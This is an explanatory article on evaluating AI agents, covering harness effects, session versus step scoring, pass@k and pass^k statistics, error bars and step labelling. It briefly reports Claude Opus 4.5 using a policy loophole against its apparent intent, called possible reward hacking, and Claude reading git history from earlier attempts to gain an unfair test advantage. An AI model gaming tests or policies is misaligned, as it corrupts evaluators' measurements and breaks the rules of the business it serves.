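# Evaluating AI agents end to end: steps, whole sessions, human judgement and automated graders

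## What an agent session is and what can be scored in it

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. A chatbot answers questions with text, but an agent can also search a shop's order records, edit files or pay out money, and it chooses which to do next. Agent evaluation measures how well such a system works by running it on test tasks or watching it with real users, and scoring what it does. Older tests of language models needed one prompt, one answer and one rule for marking the answer. An agent may take hundreds of actions before it finishes, and any of them can be right or wrong regardless of the final result.

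### How an agent works through a task

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user. The message may be an answer or a question, and when the user replies, the cycle starts again with the earlier conversation in the prompt.

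An agent's closing message is often its least important product. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is frequently the code it has written or changed on the user's machine.

The model itself never touches the files or the order records. It proposes an action in text, and the surrounding software, which engineers call the harness or scaffold, carries the action out or blocks it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, write the agent as H[M], a model M inside a harness H, and give the harness six jobs:

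- turning raw feedback into something the model can read
- selecting what goes into the prompt
- controlling retries and stopping
- translating proposals into actions
- saving memory between steps
- enforcing permissions and budgets

They also separate whether a run's final state meets the task's criterion from whether the run ended normally and left something an evaluator could score. A run can complete the task and still crash, or end normally without completing it.

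Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a test of "an agent" as a test of the harness and the model working together. How much the harness contributes is disputed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks it often matters more than the choice among leading models. Their evidence includes SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, while six leading models in the standard harness were only 4.9 points apart. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the choice of harness moved scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found no harness that led consistently on its hard tasks, and objects that nobody had measured whether changing the harness moves a score more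 than rerunning the same one. Whichever matters more, the score is for the model and harness together, so a team that changes either one has a new agent to test.

### Terms, and the rival vocabularies

A *task* is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. Each run at a task is an *attempt*, and evaluators usually make several because agents behave differently from run to run. A *step* is one unit of the agent's work, such as a model call, a tool call or a message to the user. A *session* is everything the agent does on one request or goal, so in a benchmark a session is one attempt at one task. The *transcript* is the full record of the session, and the *outcome* is the state of the world afterwards. In Anthropic's example of a flight-booking agent, the transcript may end with the agent announcing a booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.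 A *grader* is the fixed program (a coded check), language model (an LLM judge) or person that gives a score.

Few sources use exactly these terms. Companies that sell monitoring software record an agent's work in nested units. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a logging standard still in development, uses "span" for a single recorded operation, such as a tool call. Datadog's *Session-Level Evaluations* and Arize's *Trace & Session Evals* offer scoring at the level of the span, the trace and the session, as does Amazon's AWS. Langfuse groups observations into traces, and traces into sessions. LangChain, which makes the monitoring tool LangSmith, uses "run", "trace" and "thread". Maxim AI's *Session-Level vs Node-Level Metrics* contrasts sessions with nodes, while researchers tend to write about steps and trajectories.

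| Meaning | Word used here | Other words for it |
|---|---|---|
| One model call, tool call or message | step | span (Datadog, Arize, AWS); run (LangChain); observation (Langfuse); node (Maxim AI) |
| One user message and all the agent does in response | turn | trace (LangChain, Datadog) |
| Everything done on one request or goal | session | thread (LangChain); trial (Anthropic) |
| The full record of a session | transcript | trace or trajectory (Anthropic) |

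Three of these terms cause confusion. "Trace" is the most confusing, because LangChain uses it for a single turn and Anthropic uses it for the complete record of an attempt. Two teams can therefore both report "trace-level" scores after scoring different amounts of work. "Node" is nearly as confusing. Maxim AI uses it for a step, while *Agentic CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer, 2026) uses it for a component of the agent, such as a planning sub-agent, and pools all of that component's calls in its node-level findings. What a "session" includes depends on when it is considered over. Datadog treats a session as complete after 30 minutes without activity, so if a customer comes back after 40 minutes about the same problem, that return isn't part of the session the judge scored.

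### A refund, scored two ways

An online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer wants to return a desk lamp that had a list price of $80, for which they paid $72 after using a voucher. The shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery. The agent should do six things: verify the customer's identity, look up the order, check that it is eligible, compute the refund amount, tell the customer the amount and get their approval, and issue the refund. Each step is a tool call or an exchange with the customer. There are also model calls between these steps, which an evaluator could score too.

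The procedure resembles the retail rules in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. Under those rules, the agent must identify the customer by email, or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already given a user ID. Before processing a return, it must check that the order has arrived, list the details of the return and get an explicit yes from the customer. It may send the refund only to the original payment method or an existing gift card.

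In one session, the *skipped-check session*, the agent verifies the customer, finds the order and calculates a refund of $72 without checking whether the order is eligible. The customer agrees, and the agent refunds $72. The order was in fact eligible, because the lamp had arrived twelve days earlier. In another, the *wrong-figure session*, the agent carries out the first five steps correctly, including the eligibility check, and the customer agrees to $72. In the last tool call, however, the agent enters the list price and refunds $80.

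| | Skipped-check session | Wrong-figure session |
|---|---|---|
| Verify identity | 1 | 1 |
| Look up order | 1 | 1 |
| Check eligibility | 0 | 1 |
| Compute amount | 1 | 1 |
| Confirm with customer | 1 | 1 |
| Issue refund | 1 | 0 |
| **Average of steps** | **5/6** | **5/6** |
| **Session score** | **1** | **0** |

The session scores follow the rule that Yao and colleagues use in *τ-bench*, which multiplies two scores of 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database matches the reference state recorded as correct in the benchmark. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed. The skipped-check session earns 1 × 1 = 1. The wrong-figure session earns 0 × 1 = 0, because the customer heard the right amount but the database holds the wrong one.

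The two sessions have the same step average and opposite session scores. The average doesn't show which of the two faults occurred, and either fault lowers it by a sixth of the total, although a shop might care far more about one than the other. The agent that overpaid fails on the session score, but the agent that paid without checking gets full marks. Skipping the check is a procedural violation, a breach of a rule that the agent had to follow whatever the outcome. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their own scheme has this gap, since an agent could issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, against the policy, and still pass.

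Even the step scores in the table take some work to produce, because a skipped step leaves nothing in the log. A judge that reads the skipped-check session one span at a time finds five sound actions and returns 5/5. To reach 5/6, the grader needs either a list of required steps or the whole transcript and the shop's rules. The score for the refund call in that session is also debatable. The amount was right, but the agent did not yet have grounds to pay anything. A grader that judges each step in light of the earlier ones might give the call a 0, which would lower the average to 4/6.

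A score also depends on where the scored record begins and ends. When the agent asks the customer to confirm, it ends a turn, so the refund happens in the next one. In Datadog's terms, the session now holds two traces. The second contains the customer's "yes" and the payment, while the identity and eligibility checks are in the first. The prompt for the second turn may include some of that history, as it does in the loop that Bolin describes, but an evaluator should check whether it does before trusting a trace-level judge's verdict on the second trace.

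An evaluator can score more than whether the steps and the outcome are correct. Anthropic describes an example refund task with several graders on one session. Coded checks confirm that the ticket is resolved, that the refund went through and that the agent made the required tool calls, with the refund capped at $100. An LLM judge assesses whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. Another check limits the conversation to ten turns, and the log supplies token counts and response times. The evaluator can require every grader to pass, set a threshold for a weighted total, or combine the two. If the shop adds the eligibility check to the required calls and requires every grader to pass, the session that skipped the check fails. The session with the wrong figure can still pass, because a refund did go through and $80 is under the cap. To catch it, the shop would also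 have to compare the amount paid with the $72 it owed. Anthropic also recommends partial credit, because an agent that verifies the customer but then fails to process the refund is better than one that fails at once.

Agents can also be scored across many sessions. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes signals in single messages, in whole transcripts and in populations of transcripts. One skipped eligibility check might be a fluke, but the rate of skipped checks over a thousand refunds shows how reliably the agent makes the check.

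### Four choices

Anyone who evaluates the refund agent has to decide which unit to score, who or what will score it, which tasks to use, and how often to score.

Evaluators disagree about whether to score the finished session or its individual steps. Those who favour the session argue that customers have to live with the result, and that a fixed list of steps penalises agents for valid routes nobody anticipated. Anthropic advises that it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took. Those who favour steps reply that agents can reach the same result through work of different quality, and *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) criticises scoring on final answers alone for this reason. Maxim AI, which sells evaluation software, recommends using session scores to decide whether to ship a version and node scores, which cover individual steps, to find out what broke.

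Some people treat human judgement, especially that of experts in the field, as the standard against which any other grader must be checked. Others point out that people can read only a small fraction of the transcripts a heavily used agent produces, while coded checks and LLM judges can score them all.

A team can evaluate an agent on prepared tasks or on real sessions. Prepared tasks have a known right answer, and the team can repeat them exactly on every new version of the agent. Real sessions include requests that no test author thought of. The choice of tasks also limits the choice of grader, because a result can be compared with a reference state only if someone has written that state down. Live sessions have no such reference, so evaluating them relies much more on LLM judges and people.

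One reason to concentrate on tests before release is that monitoring finds a fault only after it has reached a customer. But an agent may also need continuous scoring, because the model, the harness and customers' requests keep changing after release, and last month's pass rate may no longer hold.

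## The case for scoring the finished session

The basic argument for outcome scoring is that evaluators should grade what the agent leaves behind, because users and owners have to live with it. A customer who returns a lamp wants the correct refund. They never see the transcript and have little reason to care in what order the agent looked things up. In the wrong-figure session, the agent got five of six steps right, but the shop still refunded $8 too much.

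Code can often do the grading. A program that queries the shop's database for a refund of $72 is cheap to run and gives the same answer every time, whereas a human reviewer or an LLM judge might not. Anthropic recommends coded checks wherever possible and cites two benchmarks that use them outside customer service. In WebArena, which tests agents that operate a web browser, the checks look for an order in the site's back end instead of relying on a confirmation page. In OSWorld, where agents control a desktop computer, scripts inspect files, settings and databases after the agent has finished.

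An agent can also usually reach a good outcome in several ways. The refund agent could find the lamp order by its number or through the customer's purchase history. It could read the price paid from the payment record or work it out from the list price and the voucher. A grader that required a fixed list of tool calls would fail some of these routes, even though the difference wouldn't matter to the customer or the shop. Anthropic's January 2026 guide recommends grading what the agent produced rather than the steps it took, because the company's staff found tests of exact tool sequences too brittle.

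### How outcome checks work

Each task in τ-bench includes instructions for the simulated customer and a record of the correct result, neither of which the agent sees. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. The correct result is a single change to the database, the return of the bottle with a refund to a particular credit card, and the agent's messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent can read any records and word its messages in any way, as long as the final database and the two figures are right.

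This only works if each task has exactly one correct final state. Yao and colleagues therefore described the customer's preferences in enough detail to settle every choice. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and checked the tasks with low success rates for ambiguities. The careful annotation took time, but grading afterwards was fast.

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) added telecom support tasks in *τ²-Bench* in which the simulated customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode on a mock phone. They score these tasks with assertions, small functions that each test one condition, such as whether the phone has service. Any final state that meets the condition passes, whereas a comparison of whole databases would accept only one. They built the tasks from blocks that each contain a fault, its fix and a test for the fix, and had a program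 confirm that a task counts as solved only once every fix is in place. The blocks combine into 2,285 tasks, of which the standard test uses 114. Task authors can also check the path by requiring particular tool calls, or by requiring that a statement such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue" be true of the conversation.

Coding benchmarks use software tests as their outcome check. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects, together with the changes that the projects' developers had made in response. The agent gets the report and the old code, and has to edit the code. The evaluator then runs two groups of tests:

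- **Fail-to-pass tests** failed before the developers' change and passed after it. Every task has at least one, and they show whether the agent solved the problem.
- Tests of existing functions passed before the change and must still pass. The median task has 51 of them, and they show whether the agent broke anything.

The agent succeeds only if all the tests pass. Its solution doesn't have to resemble the developers' own changes, which averaged 33 lines across 1.7 files.

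### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Evaluators summarise repeated attempts at a task with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or *pass^k*, the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds 75% of the time, its pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or 98%, and its pass^3 is 0.75³, or 42%. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one good result is enough, such as a coding assistant that proposes several solutions. It recommends pass^k for customer-facing agents, where every customer expects the agent to succeed on the first attempt.

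The 42% assumes that every task has the same success rate. Suppose instead that the agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest:

| | One attempt | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task at 75% | 75% | 98% | 42% |
| Half at 100%, half at 50% | 75% | 94% | 56% |

Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that evaluators should calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Raising the overall success rate to the power k usually gives a different number.

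If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. With three successes in four attempts, only one of the four possible groups of three qualifies, so the estimate of pass^3 is 25%. Cubing the observed 75% success rate would give 42%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average. For pass@k, the unbiased estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) showed that the corresponding shortcut gives estimates that are too low.

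The choice of measure can change the verdict on an agent. In 2024 Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of attempts at retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was below 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and often failed on others. The gap persists in newer models. GLM-5.3-Flash made three attempts at each of 48 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical work. It succeeded at least once on 26 tasks but all three times on only 15.

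Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on about 500 business tasks. Its single-attempt success rate on the banking tasks rose from 48% to 62%, but across all the tasks its pass@5 showed no significant change and its pass@20 was almost the same. The training seems mainly to have made the model more dependable at tasks it could already sometimes do. Customers benefit from that improvement, but a team that reported only pass@20 would have missed it.

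### How precise a success rate is

An agent that solves 60 of 100 tasks might have solved 55 or 66 of another hundred of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's tasks as a random draw from a much larger population of possible tasks. For pass/fail scores, the standard error of the success rate p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). For this agent, that is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it is 60% plus or minus about 10 points.

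The margin at 60% would be 14 points on the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench and 21 points on 20 tasks. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. Anthropic still advises teams to start with 20 to 50 tasks, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. A sample of that size is reasonable for spotting a jump from 30% to 80%, but far too small to tell 60% from 65%.

Running the same tasks again looks like a cheap way to get more data. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks make 1,000 sessions, and putting n = 1,000 into the formula shrinks the margin to 3 points. But this is a mistake. Ten attempts at the lamp return reveal a lot about lamp returns and nothing about exchanges or lost parcels. The attempts share one task's difficulty, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The correct variance has two parts:

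variance of the success rate = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task ÷ attempts per task) ÷ number of tasks

More attempts per task reduce only the variance within tasks. Miller gives an example where the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Two attempts per task cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. With 100 such tasks, more attempts could reduce the margin of error from 10 points to about 6, but no further. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each and got a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure.

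Repetition does help if the evaluator only wants to know how the agent does on those exact tasks, as with a fixed set that a team reruns after every change, because enough attempts can make that score as precise as the team likes. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks, called the intraclass correlation. In Miller's evenly spread example it is one third, so the other two thirds of the variation in single attempts is due to chance.

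The attempts also have to be independent, so each should start from a clean environment. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the git history from earlier attempts.

When a team compares two versions of an agent, Miller advises running both on the same tasks and analysing the difference task by task. Suppose the old version succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks and the new one on 68. If the team treats these as separate samples, the 8-point gain has a margin of error of 13 points and could easily be noise. But if the two versions differ on only 12 tasks, with the new one succeeding on 10 of them and the old one on 2, the task-by-task analysis gives a margin of under 7 points, and the improvement is probably real.

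### When the reference state rejects a good solution

In one τ²-bench airline task, a distressed customer wants to move a basic economy flight by two days. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, so the benchmark treats a refusal as the correct outcome. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy lets any passenger change cabin, and lets passengers in the other cabins change flights. It upgraded the customer and then moved the flight, which the benchmark counted as a failure.

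Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presents the solution as insightful and legitimate, but notes that in other settings such a move could count as "reward hacking" (gaming the rules). Anthropic's system card for the model, a longer technical report, however, describes the upgrade as a loophole that follows the letter of the policy but goes against its apparent intent. The customer was certainly better off, but an airline that sells cheap tickets on the condition that nobody can change them might well have preferred the refusal. I would therefore not call this a clear case of a grader rejecting a better answer.

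The ambiguity had a large effect on scores. Anthropic fixed loopholes in the airline tasks, along with several other faults in their setup and grading. Claude Opus 4.5 and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 70% on the original tasks. After the corrections, Opus 4.5 scored 87.8% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4%.

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) audited the same policies and found that 7 of the 50 airline tasks allow more than one defensible outcome. Three models succeeded in 37% of attempts at those tasks and 51% of attempts at the rest. The gap was 32 points for GPT-5, the strongest of the three on the unambiguous tasks, and about 5 points for each of the other two. In one session a customer complained about a delay, and the policy allowed a compensation certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". GPT-5 took this to mean that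 the reservation had to be changed first, so it changed the flights and sent a certificate for the correct amount, $150. It failed because the reference state did not include a flight change.

Defenders of outcome scoring can answer that the policy is at fault. Anthropic found that the model stopped using the loopholes once the policy stated that the airline meant to block every path to a modification. Where a policy does allow two outcomes, Cao recommends accepting both. Scoring steps instead wouldn't solve the problem, because a reference path would depend on the same disputed reading of the policy.

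Repairing tasks one at a time works less well. In March 2026 Sierra, which maintains the benchmark, released τ³-bench with corrections from users. Cao found that the corrections changed all seven ambiguous tasks but not the policy's wording, and that two tasks now have opposite correct answers under the same clause. The retail tasks did not have this problem. Their policy also has gaps, but the shop's tools block the actions that would exploit them.

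### Credit for part of the outcome

All-or-nothing scoring also hides progress. Suppose a customer asks a shop to refund a lamp and to correct the address on another order. An agent that does only one of these gets the same 0 as an agent that does neither, so a team whose agent improves from neither to one would see no change in its score. When Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed GPT-4o sessions, they traced 19% to requests that the agent had only partly completed.

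An evaluator can score each part of the final state separately, which gives partial credit without scoring the agent's steps. For example, a refund recorded in the database earns half a point, and a corrected address earns the other half.

Evaluators need to choose carefully which parts of a task earn credit, however. In SWE-bench, a typical task might have one fail-to-pass test and 51 tests of functions that already work. If the score were the share of tests passed, an agent that did nothing would get 98%. Some half-finished jobs are also worse than doing nothing. An agent that cancels a flight and then fails to book the replacement leaves the customer stranded, and should not get half marks for the cancellation.

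Partial credit can be combined with a strict pass mark. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, gives every attempt a graded score and reports the average. It also counts each attempt that scores at least 0.75 as a pass, and calculates pass@k and pass^k from those passes. The average registers small improvements, while pass^k shows how reliably the agent passes. The choice of pass mark can affect how agents rank. Moving it to 0.70 or 0.80 barely changed the ranking by pass^3, with a rank correlation of at least 0.89 with the original, but at 0.90 the correlation fell to 0.74. A team should therefore fix its pass mark before seeing the results.

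## The case for scoring individual steps

Partial credit for the outcome shows how much of a job an agent finished. To improve the agent, a team also needs to know where the session went wrong and what kind of mistake the agent made. Suppose the refund agent fails 30 of 100 test tasks. The session scores are the same whether it can't find the customers' orders or finds every order and then enters the wrong amounts, but the team should work on the search tool in the first case and the payment call in the second.

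Grading an agent's actions separately from its final answer can show that it failed only at the end. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models chains of up to 20 dependent requests to simulated business software, and graded the final state of the software separately from the agent's answer. On nine of the longest chains, the models failed 219 of 855 attempts. In 169 of those failures, they left the software in the correct state and only the answer was wrong or incomplete. Nearly all of the 169 came from two chains, so much of the trouble was in reporting the results of those two tasks. A single pass rate would have suggested a general weakness at long tasks.

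Other failures begin early and stay hidden. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, had ten researchers review 619 failed sessions of agents that operate a desktop computer. Four fifths of the root causes were mistakes of perception, planning or stopping, and the rest were slips such as a misplaced click. The higher-level mistakes had no visible effect for a median of 17 steps, and 60% surfaced only at the final step. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, where the first error occurred a median of 18% of the way through. They used Claude to label the errors, so I trust the pattern more than the exact figure.

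Step scores also expose wasted work. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which Claude Opus 5 completed every part of its task but at one point took 59 irrelevant steps. An outcome check would give that session full marks, even though those steps added cost and delay.

The idea of scoring individual steps comes from mathematics. Faulty reasoning can still produce the right answer, so *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) compared feedback on each step of a solution with feedback on the final answer alone. Researchers have since built step-scoring models for agents, known as process reward models, but *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that human step labels are prohibitively expensive and that the models often transfer poorly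 to new tasks.

### What a step check tests

The easiest checks to run cover the form of a tool call. A program can confirm that the tool exists, that the agent supplied every required argument in the right format, and that the call ran without an error. Maxim AI also recommends tracking how often calls fail and whether the agent retries them sensibly. The wrong-figure session would pass all these checks, because a request to refund $80 is well formed.

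The evaluator needs to know something about the task to check whether the agent chose the right tool and values. For the refund agent, a coded check can compare the amount in the payment call with the $72 the customer agreed to. *GroundEval* (2026) describes TRAJECT-Bench, a tool-use benchmark that scores tool selection, arguments and the order of dependent calls separately. Separate scores let a team distinguish an agent that picks the wrong tool from one that picks the right tool and misuses it.

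Evaluators can also check whether the agent used the facts it retrieved. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 320 tasks in fields such as finance, travel and retail, uses an LLM judge to grade this at every step (a "turn" in the paper). In one task, the agent must reconcile sales records with bank payments, and it loses marks if it rereads a file for data it already has or contradicts its earlier results. The agent in the wrong-figure session would lose marks too, because it worked out the correct amount and then entered a different one.

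Progress checks measure how far each step moves the agent towards its goal. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) splits a task into subgoals and defines progress after step t as

P(t) = subgoals that hold after step t ÷ all subgoals in the task

The change in progress from one step to the next, P(t) − P(t − 1), is positive when the agent makes progress and negative when it loses progress. Suppose an agent has completed three of four subgoals and then overwrites an address it had already corrected. Its progress falls from 75% to 50%. A check of the final state would also give 50% to an agent that never got past halfway, although the two agents need different fixes.

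Some steps are useful but make no progress, such as when the refund agent rereads the order before paying. Evaluators differ in how they score these steps. OSWorld-Pro's labelling rules generally don't count checking one's work as progress. In ClawTrack, the judge scores how well the agent verifies its results, which can contribute up to a fifth of a step's marks. A shop that wants its agent to double-check payments should therefore be wary of rewarding progress alone, because the agent could raise its score by skipping the check.

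### Fixed sequences, constraints and subgoals

The easiest way to decide which steps are right is to compare the agent's calls with one correct sequence, but this marks other valid routes as wrong.

*M^3-Bench* (2025) uses a looser comparison. Its scoring program pairs each of the agent's calls with a reference call to the same tool, regardless of order, and compares their arguments. The agent can therefore check eligibility and compute the amount in either order. It would still lose marks for finding the lamp through the customer's purchase history if the reference used the order search, because those are different tools.

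*TIER* (2026) describes a reward for training agents that needs no reference sequence. The reward combines checks on the format of the calls, the tool names, the arguments, whether the calls ran, and the final answer. Any valid sequence that reaches the correct answer earns the full reward, regardless of its length. This solves the problem of valid alternatives but loses much of the purpose of step scoring, because the session that skipped the eligibility check would get full marks, and so would one with a long detour.

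For the refund agent, a better approach is to check the shop's rules directly:

- The agent verifies the customer's identity before it uses their order records.
- It confirms that the order is eligible before it pays.
- The customer hears the amount and says yes before the agent pays.
- The payment equals the amount that the customer agreed to.

These constraints let the agent check eligibility and do the calculation in either sequence, and find the order by any method. They still catch both faulty sessions, because the first breaks rule two and the second breaks rule four. However, someone has to write the rules, and the check covers only the rules they thought of.

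Subgoals are similarly flexible if they describe results. If the subgoal is "Save the file as Presentation V2", the agent can use a menu or a keyboard shortcut. But a list of subgoals can still impose an order. In OSWorld-Pro, each subgoal is supposed to depend on the one before, and the labelling rules allow a step to target only the current subgoal or the next. One example task calls for a spreadsheet, a written report and a slide presentation. An agent could sensibly start the slides before the report, but the labelling rules don't allow that order.

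### Turning step scores into a session score

Teams comparing agents usually need one score per session. The simplest choice is the mean of the step scores, which gives 5/6 to both the skipped-check session and the wrong-figure session. Another is the lowest step score. A third option is to decide in advance which violations are serious and fail any session that contains one.

In another session, the *detour session*, the agent opens two irrelevant orders and then carries out all six refund steps correctly, so six of its eight steps are useful. The shop counts paying without an eligibility check, paying without consent and paying the wrong amount as serious.

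| Rule | Skipped-check session | Wrong-figure session | Detour session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of steps | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fail on a serious violation, otherwise the mean | fail | fail | 0.75 |

The mean ranks the detour session last, although it is the only one in which the agent followed the rules and paid the right amount. The mean also becomes less sensitive to a single mistake as sessions get longer. One wrong payment lowers the score by a sixth in a six-step session, but a 60-step session with the same mistake would still score 98%. The minimum is too strict, since it penalises a harmless detour as heavily as a wrong payment. Only the serious-violation rule separates the detour from the two faulty sessions, and it works because the shop decided in advance which mistakes count as serious.

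ClawTrack's scoring combines several of these ideas. The judge gives each step four marks between 0 and 1, for goal alignment (g), efficiency (e), use of information (i) and verification (v). The score for the step is

g × (0.4e + 0.4i + 0.2v)

Because g multiplies everything else, an efficient step towards the wrong goal scores low. In one six-step session, an agent looked up the volume of a fish bag in a university paper and found the right answer, but on the third step it opened an irrelevant page. That step scored 0.3 × (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.066. The mean over the session was 0.662, and without that step it would have been 0.78. Using the lowest step score instead of the mean would have given the session 0.066, even though the agent found the right answer.

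Wu and colleagues use the mean for this process score and deal with serious violations separately. An unsafe action, such as deleting data without permission, sets the outcome score to 0. The session passes only if the outcome scores at least 0.75 and the process at least 0.60. They tried giving more weight to later steps, but this separated good sessions from bad ones no better than the plain mean.

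I suggest a similar approach for most teams, in which any violation on a short list fails the session and the mean step score serves as a rough measure of efficiency. The minimum step score is most useful for choosing which transcripts to read.

### From step rates to session rates

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake, it completes n steps without error with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, it would succeed on the six-step refund 74% of the time and on a 20-step task 36% of the time. Raising per-step accuracy by four points, to 99%, would more than double its success rate on the 20-step task, to 82%.

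*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates that an agent's success rate on a task falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the chance of getting each step right. An agent that gets 95% of steps right falls below a 50% success rate at 14 steps, and one that gets 99% right does so at 69.

The formula is a useful baseline, but its assumptions often fail. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-task agents, cautions against treating the formula as a confirmed law.

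Agents do repair some mistakes. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do harm, the chance of a lasting error at each step falls from 5% to 5% × (1 − r). Repairing a fifth of its errors would raise its success rate over 20 steps from 36% to 44%, and repairing half, to 60%. In an experiment in *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B repaired about 19% of its faulty steps, according to an LLM judge. Hu and colleagues restarted agents at various points after their own mistakes and found that GPT-5.5 recovered in 22% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 24%. These two figures probably understate how often the agents recover in general, because every case came from a session that had ended in failure.

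An agent is also less likely to repair a mistake it notices late. Opus 4.8 recovered 29% of the time when it restarted right after the mistake, but never when it restarted 25 steps later. By then, the screenshot of the mistake had dropped out of the agent's prompt.

Wang, Wen and colleagues use a simple model with invented rates to illustrate how much repairing errors can matter. At each step, a session without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a session with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. About 10% of sessions survive 100 steps if the agent never repairs errors, and about 60% survive if it has a 25% chance of repairing the error at each step.

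Errors are also correlated, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half its tasks and 90% of steps right on the other half. Its average is still 95% per step, but it completes 56% of 20-step tasks. It fails most of the hard tasks, and its errors are concentrated there.

Wan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 94.9% of subtasks when it did them separately. If errors were independent, it would succeed on about 35% of 20-subtask chains, but it succeeded on 72.7%. Correlated errors probably explain part of the difference. The grading explains some of it too, because the grader checked only the end of the chain and the earlier results that later work depended on. Successful agents made a median of 14 tool calls on these chains, so they weren't always doing the work of 20 separate subtasks.

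Correlation can also make long tasks harder than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with number values and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the earlier conversation, the worse the models did at the 100th turn. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. The experiment used 2025 models and a deliberately simple task, so the effect may be weaker in current agents. Where it occurs, a step rate measured on short tests will overstate how well an agent does in long sessions.

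A team can't calculate an agent's session success rate from its step scores, so it has to measure both. If an agent gets 95% of steps right and still completes 70% of its 20-step tasks, the transcripts can show whether it is repairing its errors, making most of them in a few tasks, or making errors that don't affect the result.

### OSWorld-Pro: what step labels cost and what they reveal

NVIDIA's OSWorld-Pro, from September 2026, shows how much work reliable step scores can take. It has 305 tasks for agents that operate a Linux desktop through its screen, mouse and keyboard. A language model split the tasks into subgoals, people corrected them, and the final set has 2,814, or about nine per task. Annotators then worked through recorded sessions, which averaged 55 steps, and answered four questions about each step:

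- Which subgoal was the agent working on?
- Was that subgoal feasible in this environment?
- Did the step make progress towards it?
- Did the step complete it?

The annotators produced 67,264 labels. Each task took an annotator 5 to 20 hours, and the whole project took more than 5,000 hours. A second person labelled each session before seeing the first person's labels, and sent the first person's work back if the two disagreed on more than 5% of steps.

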